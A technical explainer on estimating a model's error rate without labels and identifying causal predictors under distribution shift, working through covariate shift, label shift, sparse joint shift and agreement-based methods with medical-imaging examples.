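# Estimating Risk Without Labels and Identifying Causal Predictors Under Distribution Shift

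## The two tasks and the terms they need

Machine-learning models are often used on data that differs from the data they were trained and tested on. Two statistical tasks arise when nobody has the correct answers for the new data. Unsupervised risk estimation means estimating how often a model errs on the new inputs, using only those inputs. Causal identification means working out which relationships in the data reflect cause and effect. Causal relationships are useful here because they often still hold in new settings where mere correlations fail.

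Suppose a hospital acquires a classifier for photographs of skin lesions. Another hospital trained it on photographs of its own patients, using biopsy results as the correct answers. The new hospital has thousands of photographs but no confirmed diagnoses. Its doctors need to know how often the classifier errs on their patients and which of the relationships it uses to make predictions still hold. An irregular border may indicate melanoma in any clinic, but the colour cast of a particular camera indicates melanoma only where the sickest patients were photographed with that camera.

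Some researchers have had labels from both the training and deployment settings, and their results show how much performance can drop between the two. *NeuroPlast*, a paper on classifiers for medical images, reports results for a skin-lesion model from Vienna that was tested on photographs from Barcelona without retraining. Its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas it caught fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. A chest X-ray model in the same paper dropped from 97.9% to 79.5% on images from other countries. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports an average loss of 0.12 in AUC at outside sites (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random malignant case above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance).

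Accuracy does not always drop at a new hospital, though. In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, which covers two Boston hospitals, a model trained at Beth Israel Deaconess did about as well at Massachusetts General as it had in cross-validation. It also did significantly better than a model trained at Massachusetts General and tested at Beth Israel Deaconess. So a hospital cannot predict a model's accuracy on its own patients by subtracting a fixed amount from the reported figure. The usual held-out test set doesn't help either, because it tends to come from the same population sample as the training data, as *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* points out.

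### Risk and the ways a distribution can shift

Write $x$ for the input (a photograph), $y$ for the label (the true diagnosis) and $f$ for the model. A loss $L(y, f(x))$ puts a price on each prediction, and the *risk* of the model is its expected loss:

$$R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))].$$

With 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The risk is an expectation, so it depends on the distribution. The labelled data come from the *source distribution*, $p$, and people will use the model on data from the *target distribution*, $q$. The Vienna classifier has a source risk of 0.183 and a target risk, in Barcelona, of 0.348. Unsupervised risk estimation means estimating the target risk without target labels, in this case from the Barcelona photographs alone.

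Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same, so $q(x) \neq p(x)$ and $q(y|x) = p(y|x)$. For example, the new hospital might see older patients, but a given photograph is equally likely to show melanoma at either hospital. Under *label shift*, the distribution of labels changes but the distribution of inputs given the label stays the same, so $q(y) \neq p(y)$ and $q(x|y) = p(x|y)$. Melanoma might be more common at the new hospital but look the same as before.

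Label shift alone can change the risk substantially. On the outside images, the chest X-ray model flagged 99.4% of the pneumonias and cleared only 59.4% of the normal chests. These two rates and their complements make up its *confusion matrix*, the table of probabilities that a model predicts class $i$ when the true class is $j$. The overall accuracy of 79.5% implies that about half of the images showed pneumonia. At a clinic where one patient in ten has pneumonia, the same confusion matrix would give an accuracy of $0.1 \times 0.994 + 0.9 \times 0.594 = 0.634$. The error rate would rise from 20.5% to 36.6% solely because a smaller share of patients has pneumonia.

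### What unlabelled data can settle

A quantity is *identifiable* if the observable distributions, together with the stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II* (Balasubramanian, Donmez and Lebanon, 2010) formally defines a family of distributions $p_\alpha$ as identifiable when $p_\alpha(x) = p_{\alpha'}(x)$ for every $x$ implies $\alpha = \alpha'$. If two different parameter values gave the same distribution of observable data, no amount of that data could show which one is correct.

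Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010) first posed the task formally in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, asking whether a target risk is identifiable without labels. Their examples include hospitals that release a classifier but keep their patients' records private, models that learned from past data and are now applied to present data, and companies that sell predictors as black boxes. Some assumption about the target is unavoidable because the unseen labels could otherwise be anything, as Steinhardt and Liang (2016) note in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*. Donmez and colleagues assume that the label frequencies are known, as the frequency of a disease often is.

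Their simplest case fits on the back of an envelope. Let a fraction $\pi$ of the new patients have the disease, and suppose that the classifier is right with the same probability $\theta$ on the sick and on the healthy. The fraction $m$ of patients that it flags is then

$$m = \pi\theta + (1-\pi)(1-\theta), \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = \frac{m-(1-\pi)}{2\pi-1}.$$

If 20% of patients have the disease and the classifier flags 26% of patients, we can calculate that $\theta$ is 0.9 and the risk is 0.1 without any confirmed diagnoses. If half of the patients have the disease, the classifier flags half of them regardless of its accuracy, so $\theta$ is not identifiable. When the disease frequency is close to one half, $\theta$ is hard to estimate accurately because small sampling errors in the flagged fraction $m$ cause large errors in $\theta$.

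The risk estimate depends on the classifier being equally accurate on sick and healthy patients. Without that assumption, the same 26% flag rate could come from a classifier that is right on 50% of the sick and 80% of the healthy, whose risk is 0.26. Donmez and colleagues prove that data from one unlabelled population cannot distinguish such classifiers. A second population makes this possible if its disease frequency differs and the disease looks the same in both. At a second hospital where 40% of patients are sick, the 90/90 classifier would flag 42% and the 50/80 classifier 32%.

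In the imagined clinic where one patient in ten has pneumonia, falsely assuming symmetry would make the formula underestimate the chest X-ray model's accuracy by 9 percentage points. The model would flag 46.5% of patients, from which the formula gives an accuracy of 54.4%, when the true accuracy is 63.4%. The formula sometimes returns a number below 0 or above 1, which reveals the error, but here the estimate is within the possible range.

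Several predictors provide more information than one if their errors are unrelated. The usual assumption is *conditional independence given the label*, which means that once the true label is known, one predictor's output doesn't help predict another's. A photograph classifier and a blood test for the same disease will tend to agree across all patients, since both track the disease. Conditional independence requires that among the sick alone, and among the healthy alone, they agree no more often than chance would produce. If each detects 80% of sick patients, then 64% of sick patients should test positive on both. Two classifiers applied to the same blurred photograph will probably violate this assumption.

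Donmez and colleagues saw the effect of a violation in their experiment on Amazon reviews. They trained sentiment classifiers on 300 reviews of one type of product, then estimated the classifiers' error rates on reviews of other types, given only that 75% of reviews were positive.

| Target reviews | Training error used as the estimate | Each classifier on its own | Classifiers jointly, with conditional independence |
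|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| DVDs | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Kitchen | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Electronics | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The entries are average absolute distances from the true value, so smaller is better. Both unsupervised estimates are much more accurate than the training error. The joint estimate should have been the best of the three but came second, which Donmez and colleagues attribute to the failure of conditional independence. The result in the better column is encouraging but has no proof, because they let accuracy differ between positive and negative reviews and report a single label frequency, while their theorem for that case needs two populations.

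### Causes, parents and environments

The doctors' other question, about which relationships still hold, needs a vocabulary for how the data came about. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one for each variable, that gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. Here is a small one for a lung disease:

- smoking: $S = N_S$
- disease: $Y = g(S, N_Y)$
- portable scanner: $X = h(Y, N_X)$

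The terms $N_S$, $N_Y$ and $N_X$ are independent noise. The last equation reflects the fact that staff bring a portable scanner to the bed when patients are too sick to walk to the radiology department. The *causal graph* has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here $S \to Y \to X$. The *causal parents* of a variable are its direct causes, so smoking is the only parent of disease. An *environment* is a known group of data whose distribution may differ from that of other groups, such as the data from one hospital, or from one hospital in one year.

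Suppose that 30% of patients at the first hospital smoke, and that 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have the disease, so the overall rate is 9.5%. Staff use the portable scanner for 60% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. A patient scanned with the portable machine then has a 39% chance of disease, so scanner type is a very useful predictor at this hospital. The second hospital has the same patients but uses portable scanners for everyone. A model trained at the first hospital on scanner type alone would give every patient at the second a 39% chance of disease, although the true rate is still 9.5%. Only $h$ differs between the hospitals. The equation for $Y$ is the same, so smokers have a 20% chance of disease at both.

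That is why it helps to predict from causal parents when a distribution changes, as long as the change leaves the label's own equation the same. A new treatment that protects smokers would alter $g$, and predictions based on smoking would then be misleading too.

### Partially specified models

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 review by Amodei and colleagues, brought the two tasks together, discussing unsupervised risk estimation and causal identification under one heading with two tools from econometrics. The method of moments picks parameters so that averages implied by the assumptions match averages in the data. Limited-information maximum likelihood fits one equation of a larger system and leaves the others largely unspecified. The Future of Life Institute's survey of research topics, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), borrows from the review and lists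 risk estimation, causal identification and limited-information maximum likelihood side by side.

What the four have in common is a *partially specified model*, which assumes some features of the distribution and leaves the rest open. The review's example is a regression,

$$y = wx + v, \quad E[v|x] = 0,$$

where $v$ is noise that averages zero at every value of $x$. Nothing else about the noise is fixed. It need not be normal, and its spread may depend on $x$. Multiply the equation by $x$ and take expectations. Since $E[xv] = 0$, what remains is $E[xy] = wE[x^2]$, and therefore

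$$w = \frac{E[xy]}{E[x^2]},$$

as long as $x$ is not always zero. Both averages are observable in labelled source data, so $w$ is identifiable without a noise model. (With several inputs the same argument gives $w = E[xx^\top]^{-1}E[xy]$, if the inverse exists.)

Now let somebody predict with another slope $u$. The expected squared error is

$$E[(y-ux)^2] = (w-u)^2E[x^2] + E[v^2],$$

because the cross term contains $E[xv]$ and vanishes. The choice $u = w$ minimises this for any distribution of $x$ at all. A slope from one hospital's patients is therefore still the best slope for another's, provided that the two assumptions hold there too.

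One of those assumptions is that the relationship is a straight line. When it is false, the best line can change with the distribution of $x$. If the true relationship is $y = x^2$, the best line has slope 1 when $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slope 3 when it is spread evenly between 1 and 2. More data from the lower range would not bring the first line closer to the second, because the first is already the best line for that range.

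Knowing the best slope does not determine the risk either. Suppose the noise is $\pm 1$ for the source patients and $\pm 10$ for a target group with larger values of $x$. The slope $w$ is optimal for both groups, but the expected squared error rises from 1 to 100. A hospital could therefore know the correct slope and still have a predictor too inaccurate to use.

Risk estimation allows a different kind of partial specification, because it only needs a model of the errors, not of inputs such as photographs. Balasubramanian and colleagues take a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features into one score, and assume that the score follows a normal distribution within each class. They then fit a mixture of two normal curves to the unlabelled scores and compute the risk from the fit. The risk is identifiable if one label is more common than the other and we know which. For text, handwritten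 digits and faces, the scores looked roughly normal, though less so when the classifier put weight on only a few features.

### Why the review wanted this for safety

Covariate shift assumes that the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same, which a hospital without diagnoses cannot test. Amodei and colleagues objected to this on safety grounds, since a system that relies on an untestable assumption can fail silently. Assumptions such as normally distributed scores within each diagnosis are easier to check, because the hospital can compare the histogram of unlabelled scores with the fitted mixture. A bad match suggests a problem, though a good match does not prove that the two fitted curves correspond to the two diagnoses.

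Their other argument is that a risk estimate can be useful even when the model cannot be fixed. If the new data look nothing like the old, accurate predictions may be impossible, but the risk estimate only has to be large enough to rule the model out. Suppose a hospital will not use a classifier with an error rate above 10%. If the true rate is 35%, the hospital will correctly reject the classifier whether the estimate is 25% or 45%.

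Relying on a risk estimate made without labels assumes that the estimator still works where the model fails. Suppose an estimator infers accuracy from how often several classifiers agree. If an unfamiliar camera leads them all to the same wrong diagnosis, their agreement rises and the estimated risk is small. Steinhardt and Liang describe a more extreme case, in which the meanings of two labels swap between training and use. The unlabelled data are unchanged, so no estimator that uses only those data can detect that every right answer is now wrong.

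## Choosing an assumption about how the data have shifted

A hospital that wants to estimate a classifier's risk from unlabelled photographs must first assume something about what its patients have in common with the source patients. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that such an assumption is necessary even if there is no sampling error and the hospital knows exactly the source distribution of inputs and labels and the target distribution of inputs. Without further assumptions, the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if $q(y|x)$, the target distribution of labels given inputs, is identifiable.

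If only one $q(y|x)$ fits what the hospital knows, the hospital can compute the error rate by averaging, over target photographs, the probability that the classifier is wrong. To prove the converse, suppose that two candidates fit but disagree about some photographs. A classifier could answer "benign" wherever the first candidate gives melanoma a higher probability than the second does, and "melanoma" wherever it gives a lower one. On every photograph where the candidates disagree, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under the first candidate than under the second. The same data are therefore consistent with two different error rates.

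No estimator works for every shift, because an estimator computes one number from the data, and the same data can be consistent with two different error rates. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to average thresholded confidence, the estimator they propose.

We can also make an assumption about the classifier instead of the shift. The back-of-the-envelope formula of Donmez and colleagues assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on sick and healthy people, so it can recover the error rate without identifying $q(y|x)$ for each photograph.

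### Two error rates from the same data

Let $x = 1$ if a lesion has an irregular border and $x = 0$ if it doesn't, and let the model diagnose melanoma ($y = 1$) exactly when $x = 1$. At the source hospital, 10% of lesions are melanomas. An irregular border appears in 90% of melanomas and 20% of benign lesions. The model therefore misses 10% of melanomas and wrongly flags 20% of benign lesions, so its source error rate is $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.19$.

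The new hospital has no diagnoses. It observes only that 55% of its lesions have an irregular border, compared with 27% at the source.

Under label shift, melanomas and benign lesions each have irregular borders as often as they did at the source, so the melanoma rate $\pi$ must satisfy $0.9\pi + 0.2(1-\pi) = 0.55$. That gives $\pi = 0.5$ and an error rate of $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.15$. Under covariate shift, a lesion with an irregular border is as likely to be a melanoma as it was at the source, where a third of irregular lesions were melanomas ($0.09/0.27$). The model is then wrong on two thirds of the irregular lesions and 1.4% of the regular ones, for an error rate of $0.55 \times 0.667 + 0.45 \times 0.014 \approx 0.37$.

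| At the new hospital | If label shift holds | If covariate shift holds |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions with an irregular border | 55% | 55% |
| Melanoma rate | 50% | 19% |
| Chance of melanoma given an irregular border | 82% | 33% |
| Chance of melanoma given a regular border | 11% | 1.4% |
| Error rate | 0.15 | 0.37 |

We can observe only the first row. The model has either improved slightly or become almost twice as bad, and a million more photographs would not help us decide which.

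Garg and colleagues construct a similar example from two normal distributions. Their claim that the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier is too strong, because one term in their derivation has the wrong sign. Suppose that half of the source lesions are melanomas and that a model of this kind classifies 80% of each class correctly. Both assumptions then give an error rate of 0.2, whatever the share of irregular borders at the new hospital. The paper's conclusion still holds, because a single classifier with two possible error rates is enough to prove it.

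### Covariate shift: weighting the source examples

If $q(y|x) = p(y|x)$, the source and target distributions differ only in how often each input occurs. Giving more weight to source examples that are common in the target corrects for this:

$$R_q(f) = E_p\left[w(x)\,L(y, f(x))\right], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

This is called *importance weighting*. Estimating $q(x)$ and $p(x)$ separately is infeasible for photographs, but the method requires only their ratio, which an ordinary classifier can estimate.

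1. Set aside labelled source examples that played no part in training the model.
2. Pool source and target inputs, mark each one "source" or "target", and train a second classifier to predict the mark. Let $c(x)$ be its probability for "target".
3. Convert that probability into a weight, $w(x) = \frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$, where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of source and target inputs in the pool.
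4. Multiply the model's loss on each example set aside in step 1 by its weight, and average.

With equal numbers from both hospitals, an irregular lesion comes from the target hospital with probability $0.55/0.82 = 0.67$, so its weight is 2.04. A regular lesion has a weight of 0.62. False alarms make up 0.18 of the source data and missed melanomas 0.01, so the weighted error rate is $0.18 \times 2.04 + 0.01 \times 0.62 \approx 0.37$, as before.

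The method requires that every kind of target input also occurs in the source. If a new camera produces photographs unlike any in the source, there are no source examples to weight up, and the average leaves those photographs out. When the requirement is met, the true weights average exactly 1 over the source, so estimated weights that average 0.6 suggest that much of the target is missing from the source or that the second classifier's probabilities are poor.

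Large weights also make the estimate noisy. For a loss between 0 and 1, the variance of the weighted loss is at most $E_p[w^2]$, and *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to justify penalising large weights during estimation. The usual diagnostic is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

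roughly the number of unweighted examples that would give an equally precise average. In the lesion example, 1,000 labelled source photographs are worth about 715. But suppose there were ten features, independent of one another at both hospitals and each shifted as much as this one. The weights would multiply, and the 1,000 photographs would be worth about 35. With twenty such features they would be worth about one.

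*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) recommends selecting features before weighting. *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift* (2017) shows that projecting the data onto fewer dimensions raises the effective sample size on average but biases the estimate. For example, if melanoma depends on age and the analyst drops age, the covariate shift assumption can fail for the remaining features even when it holds for the full input. Capping the largest weights also reduces variance but adds bias.

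A large effective sample size doesn't mean that covariate shift holds. In the lesion example, the effective sample size is 715 out of 1,000, but the estimate is still wrong by 22 percentage points if the shift is actually label shift.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, encountered the same problem in a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. Subscribers' recorded activity can fall because they listen less, in which case more of them will leave, or because a failed database join fills in zeros for people who listen as much as ever. Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which pairs each new record with a labelled old one, assuming that the features have shifted but the outcomes haven't. The entries are average errors in estimating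 the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

| What lowered recorded activity | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed for half of the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked very well when its assumption was true. It did worse than doing nothing when the assumption was false or when both causes of shift were present.

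### Label shift: inverting the confusion matrix

Label shift is often plausible in diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model that flags 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. They ask how to estimate the true rate of pneumonia in January using only earlier labelled data and unlabelled January X-rays.

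If sick patients look as they did before, a fixed model flags the same proportion of them as before, and likewise for healthy patients. The confusion matrix $C$, with entries $C_{ij} = p(\hat y = i\,|\,y = j)$, therefore carries over to the target. The frequencies of the predicted labels are then

$$q(\hat y) = C\,q(y), \quad\text{so}\quad q(y) = C^{-1}q(\hat y).$$

An analyst measures $C$ on labelled source data that did not train the model, counts the model's predictions on the target, and solves for the label frequencies. The target risk follows by weighting each class's error rate by its new frequency. With two classes the solution is

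$$q(y=1) = \frac{m - a_0}{a_1 - a_0},$$

where $m$ is the share of target patients that the model flags, and $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the shares that it flags among the sick and the healthy. For the lesions this is $(0.55 - 0.2)/(0.9 - 0.2) = 0.5$, which gives the error rate of 0.15. Donmez and colleagues solved the same equation the other way round. They took the disease frequency as known and calculated the accuracy.

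The model can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as $C$ is invertible and every class in the target also occurs in the source. Epidemiologists used a forerunner of the estimator in 1966. For several classes, *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) gives the underlying condition, which does not depend on any model, that the input distributions of the classes must be linearly independent. If photographs of one skin disease looked exactly like an even mixture of photographs of two others, no method could tell an outbreak of the first from equal outbreaks of the other two.

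An invertible matrix can still be useless in practice. If a model flags 15% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, the denominator is 0.05. An error of one percentage point in $m$, which is ordinary for a sample of 1,000 photographs, then moves the estimated disease rate by 20 points. The estimated risk moves by 15 points, because the model's error rate is 75 points higher on the sick (85%) than on the healthy (10%).

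For $k$ classes, Lipton and colleagues bound the error in the label weights $w_j = q(y=j)/p(y=j)$. With $n$ labelled source examples and $m_t$ target inputs, with high probability,

$$\|\hat w - w\|^2 \le \frac{c}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n} + \frac{k\log m_t}{m_t}\right).$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the table of joint probabilities $p(\hat y = i, y = j)$, which is zero when the table is not invertible. Halving $\sigma$ quadruples the bound. Rare classes loosen the bound even for a perfect classifier, because $\sigma$ is then the source frequency of the rarest class.

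There are several remedies for a nearly singular matrix:

- Use the model's probabilities instead of its final answers. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) calls the result a soft confusion matrix, and it can be invertible even if the model never predicts a rare class outright.
- Merge classes that the model confuses. This gives up their separate frequencies but can save the others.
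- Among several available models, choose the one with the largest $\sigma$, which requires only source labels.
- Find the non-negative frequencies that come closest to solving the equation. Direct inversion can return negative ones, which Lipton and colleagues set to zero.

As a fallback, the published algorithm sets every weight to 1 when $\sigma$ is below a threshold. This is sensible for retraining a model, but when estimating risk it gives the source error rate, as if nothing had changed. Anyone who runs the procedure should therefore disclose when the fallback was used.

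Labels can also be continuous, such as the depth of a tumour. For these, Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025) estimate the ratio $q(y)/p(y)$ as a curve in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They start from a guess at the curve and improve it by repeating the same estimation procedure.

Unlabelled data can rule out label shift. Under label shift, the target inputs must be a mixture of the source's sick and healthy inputs, so weighting the source by $\hat w$ should reproduce the distribution of every feature in the target, up to sampling error. Suppose 60% of melanomas and 10% of benign lesions at the source have uneven colour. If half of the new hospital's lesions are melanomas, 35% of its lesions should have uneven colour. A share of 12% would rule out label shift. Lipton and colleagues propose a version of this check that compares many features at once. Border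 shape alone is not enough for the check, because label shift is consistent with any share of irregular borders between 20% and 90%.

Covariate shift has no equivalent test. It permits any distribution of target inputs within the range of the source inputs, so unlabelled data in that range can never contradict it.

Some analysts have a correction in mind and want to know whether new data are consistent with it. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) provides a way to check the correction as data arrive, but leaves measuring the size of the shift to Lipton and colleagues' method.

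### Sparse joint shift: a few features and the label move together

At a new hospital the patients may be older and melanoma may also have become more common among the old in particular. Covariate shift fails because the disease rate at a given age has changed, and label shift fails because melanoma patients are now older. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, proposed *sparse joint shift* for such cases. The label and a small set of features $x_I$ may shift together in any way, but the remaining features keep their distribution given those:

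$$q(x_{\text{rest}}\,|\,x_I, y) = p(x_{\text{rest}}\,|\,x_I, y).$$

If the analyst knows which features shifted, this amounts to label shift within each group defined by those features. Suppose that 60% of infected old people and 10% of uninfected old people have a fever. If half of the old people in the target have a fever, then $(0.5 - 0.1)/(0.6 - 0.1) = 80\%$ of the old people in the target are infected. The analyst repeats the calculation for the young and counts the people in each group.

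Usually the analyst doesn't know which features shifted and must find them from the same unlabelled data. Chen and colleagues prove that this is possible if, for every candidate set, the features outside it still distinguish the labels (again in the sense of linear independence). The number of shifted features can't exceed half of the total, because otherwise the true set and a false one could together cover every feature, leaving no fixed features to use in choosing between them.

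The SEES method has two versions. The version for categorical features tries each candidate set of features, finds weights $w(x_I, y)$ that make the source data resemble the target data in features and model predictions, and keeps the set with the best match. It then estimates the target risk as the weighted average of the source losses. The version for continuous features builds the weights from simple functions and penalises using many features.

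Chen and colleagues tested this on records of COVID-19 tests. In the source data, 40% of both the old and the young tested positive. The researchers resampled the target data so that 80% of the old and 50% of the young tested positive. Old people who tested positive should therefore get a weight of 2 and young people 1.25, but label shift allows only one weight for all positives. The model's accuracy actually fell by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated a fall of 16.7 points, Lipton and colleagues' label-shift method 26.3, and a covariate-shift method called KLIEP 1.6.

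That experiment was designed to satisfy the assumption. On real changes between US states and between years, the continuous version's typical error in estimating the change in accuracy was 2.9 points for predicting employment, 1.9 for income and 1.7 for insurance. The label-shift method's errors were 5.2, 3.0 and 2.1, and KLIEP's were 5.2, 3.4 and 5.0. The categorical version did slightly worse than the label-shift method on insurance (2.2), and both versions are slightly less accurate than that method when label shift is exactly true. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) reports inconsistencies in the SEES algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution.

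Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, published in May, avoid estimating the full ratio of the two distributions. They choose a list of functions $\Phi(x)$ and look for weights that give the source the same averages of $\Phi$ as the target. Many sets of weights would do this, so they take the one closest to equal weights, as measured by KL divergence. It has a simple form,

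$$w_i \propto \exp\left(\xi^\top\Phi(x_i)\right),$$

and finding $\xi$ is a convex problem with one unknown per function. Matching means alone would not be enough. Values of $-1$ and $+1$ have the same mean as values of $-2$ and $+2$, but a classifier with a threshold at 1.5 treats them differently. In practice Amoukou and colleagues divide every feature, and the model's own prediction, into ten bins and match the share of data in each.

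These weights depend on $x$ and not on $y$, so the method cannot escape the two-answers problem. In the lesion example it would match the share of irregular borders, arrive at the covariate-shift weights and return 0.37, even if label shift holds and the truth is 0.15. Amoukou and colleagues' guarantee allows for this. When the functions in $\Phi$ are rich enough, the gap between estimated and true risk is at most

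$$\lambda = \min_h\left[R_{p^*}(h) + R_q(h)\right],$$

where $p^*$ is the weighted source and $h$ ranges over the available predictors. The guarantee is thus useful only if a single predictor does well on both distributions. For the lesions under label shift, the best single predictor is the model itself, with $\lambda = 0.37 + 0.15 = 0.52$, so the guarantee is true but says almost nothing. Without target labels the hospital cannot compute $\lambda$.

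The experimental results are much better than that would suggest. Amoukou and colleagues simulated sparse joint shifts in three tabular datasets and measured risk as the average distance between predicted probability and true label. In the most damaging shifts, where risk rose by 0.27 to 0.34, their estimates were off by 0.064 on average. The two SEES versions were off by 0.222 and 0.235, and estimates using weights from a source-versus-target classifier were off by 0.249. The classifier's weights also depend only on the inputs, so the guarantee doesn't explain why the new method did so much better. Census data from different states and years provide firmer evidence, because the change in labels occurred naturally. Where risk rose by 0.24 to 0.34, the new method's average error was 0.055, against 0.163 to 0.186 for the others. In the simulated experiments, the new method took about 5 seconds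 per shift, compared with 448 for the continuous version of SEES.

### When some source labels are missing too

Every procedure so far assumes that the labelled source examples represent the source. Biopsied lesions rarely do, because doctors biopsy the lesions that worry them. If the source hospital biopsied 90% of irregular lesions and 10% of regular ones, the model's error rate would be 0.52 on biopsied lesions, although it is 0.19 on all source lesions.

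Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine this problem with covariate shift. Let $D = 1$ if a source patient has a label and $e(x)$ be the probability of one for a patient with features $x$. Then

$$R_q(f) = E_p\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\cdot\frac{D}{e(x)}\cdot L\right].$$

Each biopsied regular lesion stands for ten regular lesions, so dividing by $e(x)$ restores the source error rate of 0.19, and weighting by the density ratio then raises it to 0.37. This method relies on four assumptions. Two are untestable, namely that covariate shift holds and that whether a patient has a label is unrelated to the outcome once $x$ is known. The other two are that every kind of source patient has some chance of a label and that the density ratio has an upper limit.

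Multiplying two estimated weights is unstable, so their estimator starts from a model $\hat\mu(x)$ of the expected loss, fitted to labelled source patients. It averages $\hat\mu$ over the target patients and uses the weights only to correct its mistakes:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{\text{target}}\hat\mu(x_i) + \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{\text{labelled source}}\frac{\hat w(x_i)}{\hat e(x_i)}\left(L_i - \hat\mu(x_i)\right).$$

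The remaining bias depends on the error in $\hat\mu$ multiplied by the errors in the weights, so it is small if either $\hat\mu$ or the weights are accurate. $\hat\mu$, $\hat w$ and $\hat e$ are fitted on one part of the data, and the average is computed on another.

Ulichney and Coston tried this on records of intensive-care patients from several US hospitals. They first used real patient features with simulated outcomes and testing decisions. Their estimator had the least bias at all three shifted hospitals, though at one the uncertainty was too large to say which method had the lowest overall error. They also used real laboratory tests, where the true result is unknown for patients whose doctors ordered no test. For a marker of heart failure at two hospitals, the unadjusted source error was well below their combined estimate.

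The stress tests included an unrecorded variable that influenced both testing and outcomes. For example, a doctor might order a test because a patient looks unwell, but not record the patient's appearance. Every estimator became more biased as the variable's influence grew.

### What unlabelled data can rule out

Verifying covariate shift or label shift requires target labels, as *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) points out. Unlabelled data can at best show that an assumption is false or that an estimate is too noisy to use.

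| Assumption | What stays fixed | What can be tested without target labels | Typical sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Distribution of labels given inputs | Whether target inputs also occur in the source; whether weights average 1 | A few examples carry most of the weight; no sign at all if the label distribution given inputs has changed |
| Label shift | Distribution of inputs given the label | Whether the weighted source reproduces the target's features | Negative label frequencies; features that don't match; estimates that swing between samples |
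| Sparse joint shift | Distribution of the other features given the label and the shifted features | Whether some small set of shifted features can explain the target inputs | No small set fits, or several fit and give different risks |
| One predictor does well on both the weighted source and the target (entropic projection) | No particular distribution | Whether weights exist that match the chosen averages | Target averages outside the range of the source; no sign if $\lambda$ is large |
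| Covariate shift with selective source labels | Distribution of labels given inputs, with labelling unrelated to the outcome given inputs | Whether every kind of source patient has some chance of a label | Very small labelling probabilities; no sign if an unrecorded variable drives testing |
| Change in recording only | True features and outcomes | Whether logs show failed joins or stale data | A sudden rise in zeros or missing values |

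## Estimating error from conditionally independent predictions

Covariate shift and label shift are both assumptions about how the target relates to the labelled source, and the hospital can never fully check them. If it has several classifiers, it can ignore the source and measure how often they agree on its own photographs, since two classifiers that are usually right will usually agree. If their errors are independent given the label, the agreement rates of three classifiers are enough to calculate each one's accuracy, however much the new patients differ from the old.

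### Three classifiers and their agreement rates

Call the classifiers A, B and C, with accuracies $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. Assume that their errors are independent given the label and that each is equally accurate on melanomas and on benign lesions. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so A and B agree on a fraction

$$a_{AB} = p_Ap_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

of the photographs. Now write $q = 2p - 1$, which is 0 for a classifier that tosses a coin and 1 for a perfect one. The equation becomes

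$$2a_{AB} - 1 = q_Aq_B.$$

Three classifiers give three such products, and dividing one into the other two isolates a single classifier:

$$q_A^2 = \frac{(2a_{AB}-1)(2a_{AC}-1)}{2a_{BC}-1}.$$

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of the photographs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products $q_Aq_B$, $q_Aq_C$ and $q_Bq_C$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so $q_A^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$ and $q_A = 0.8$. Then $q_B = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6$ and $q_C = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4$. The accuracies of A, B and C are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

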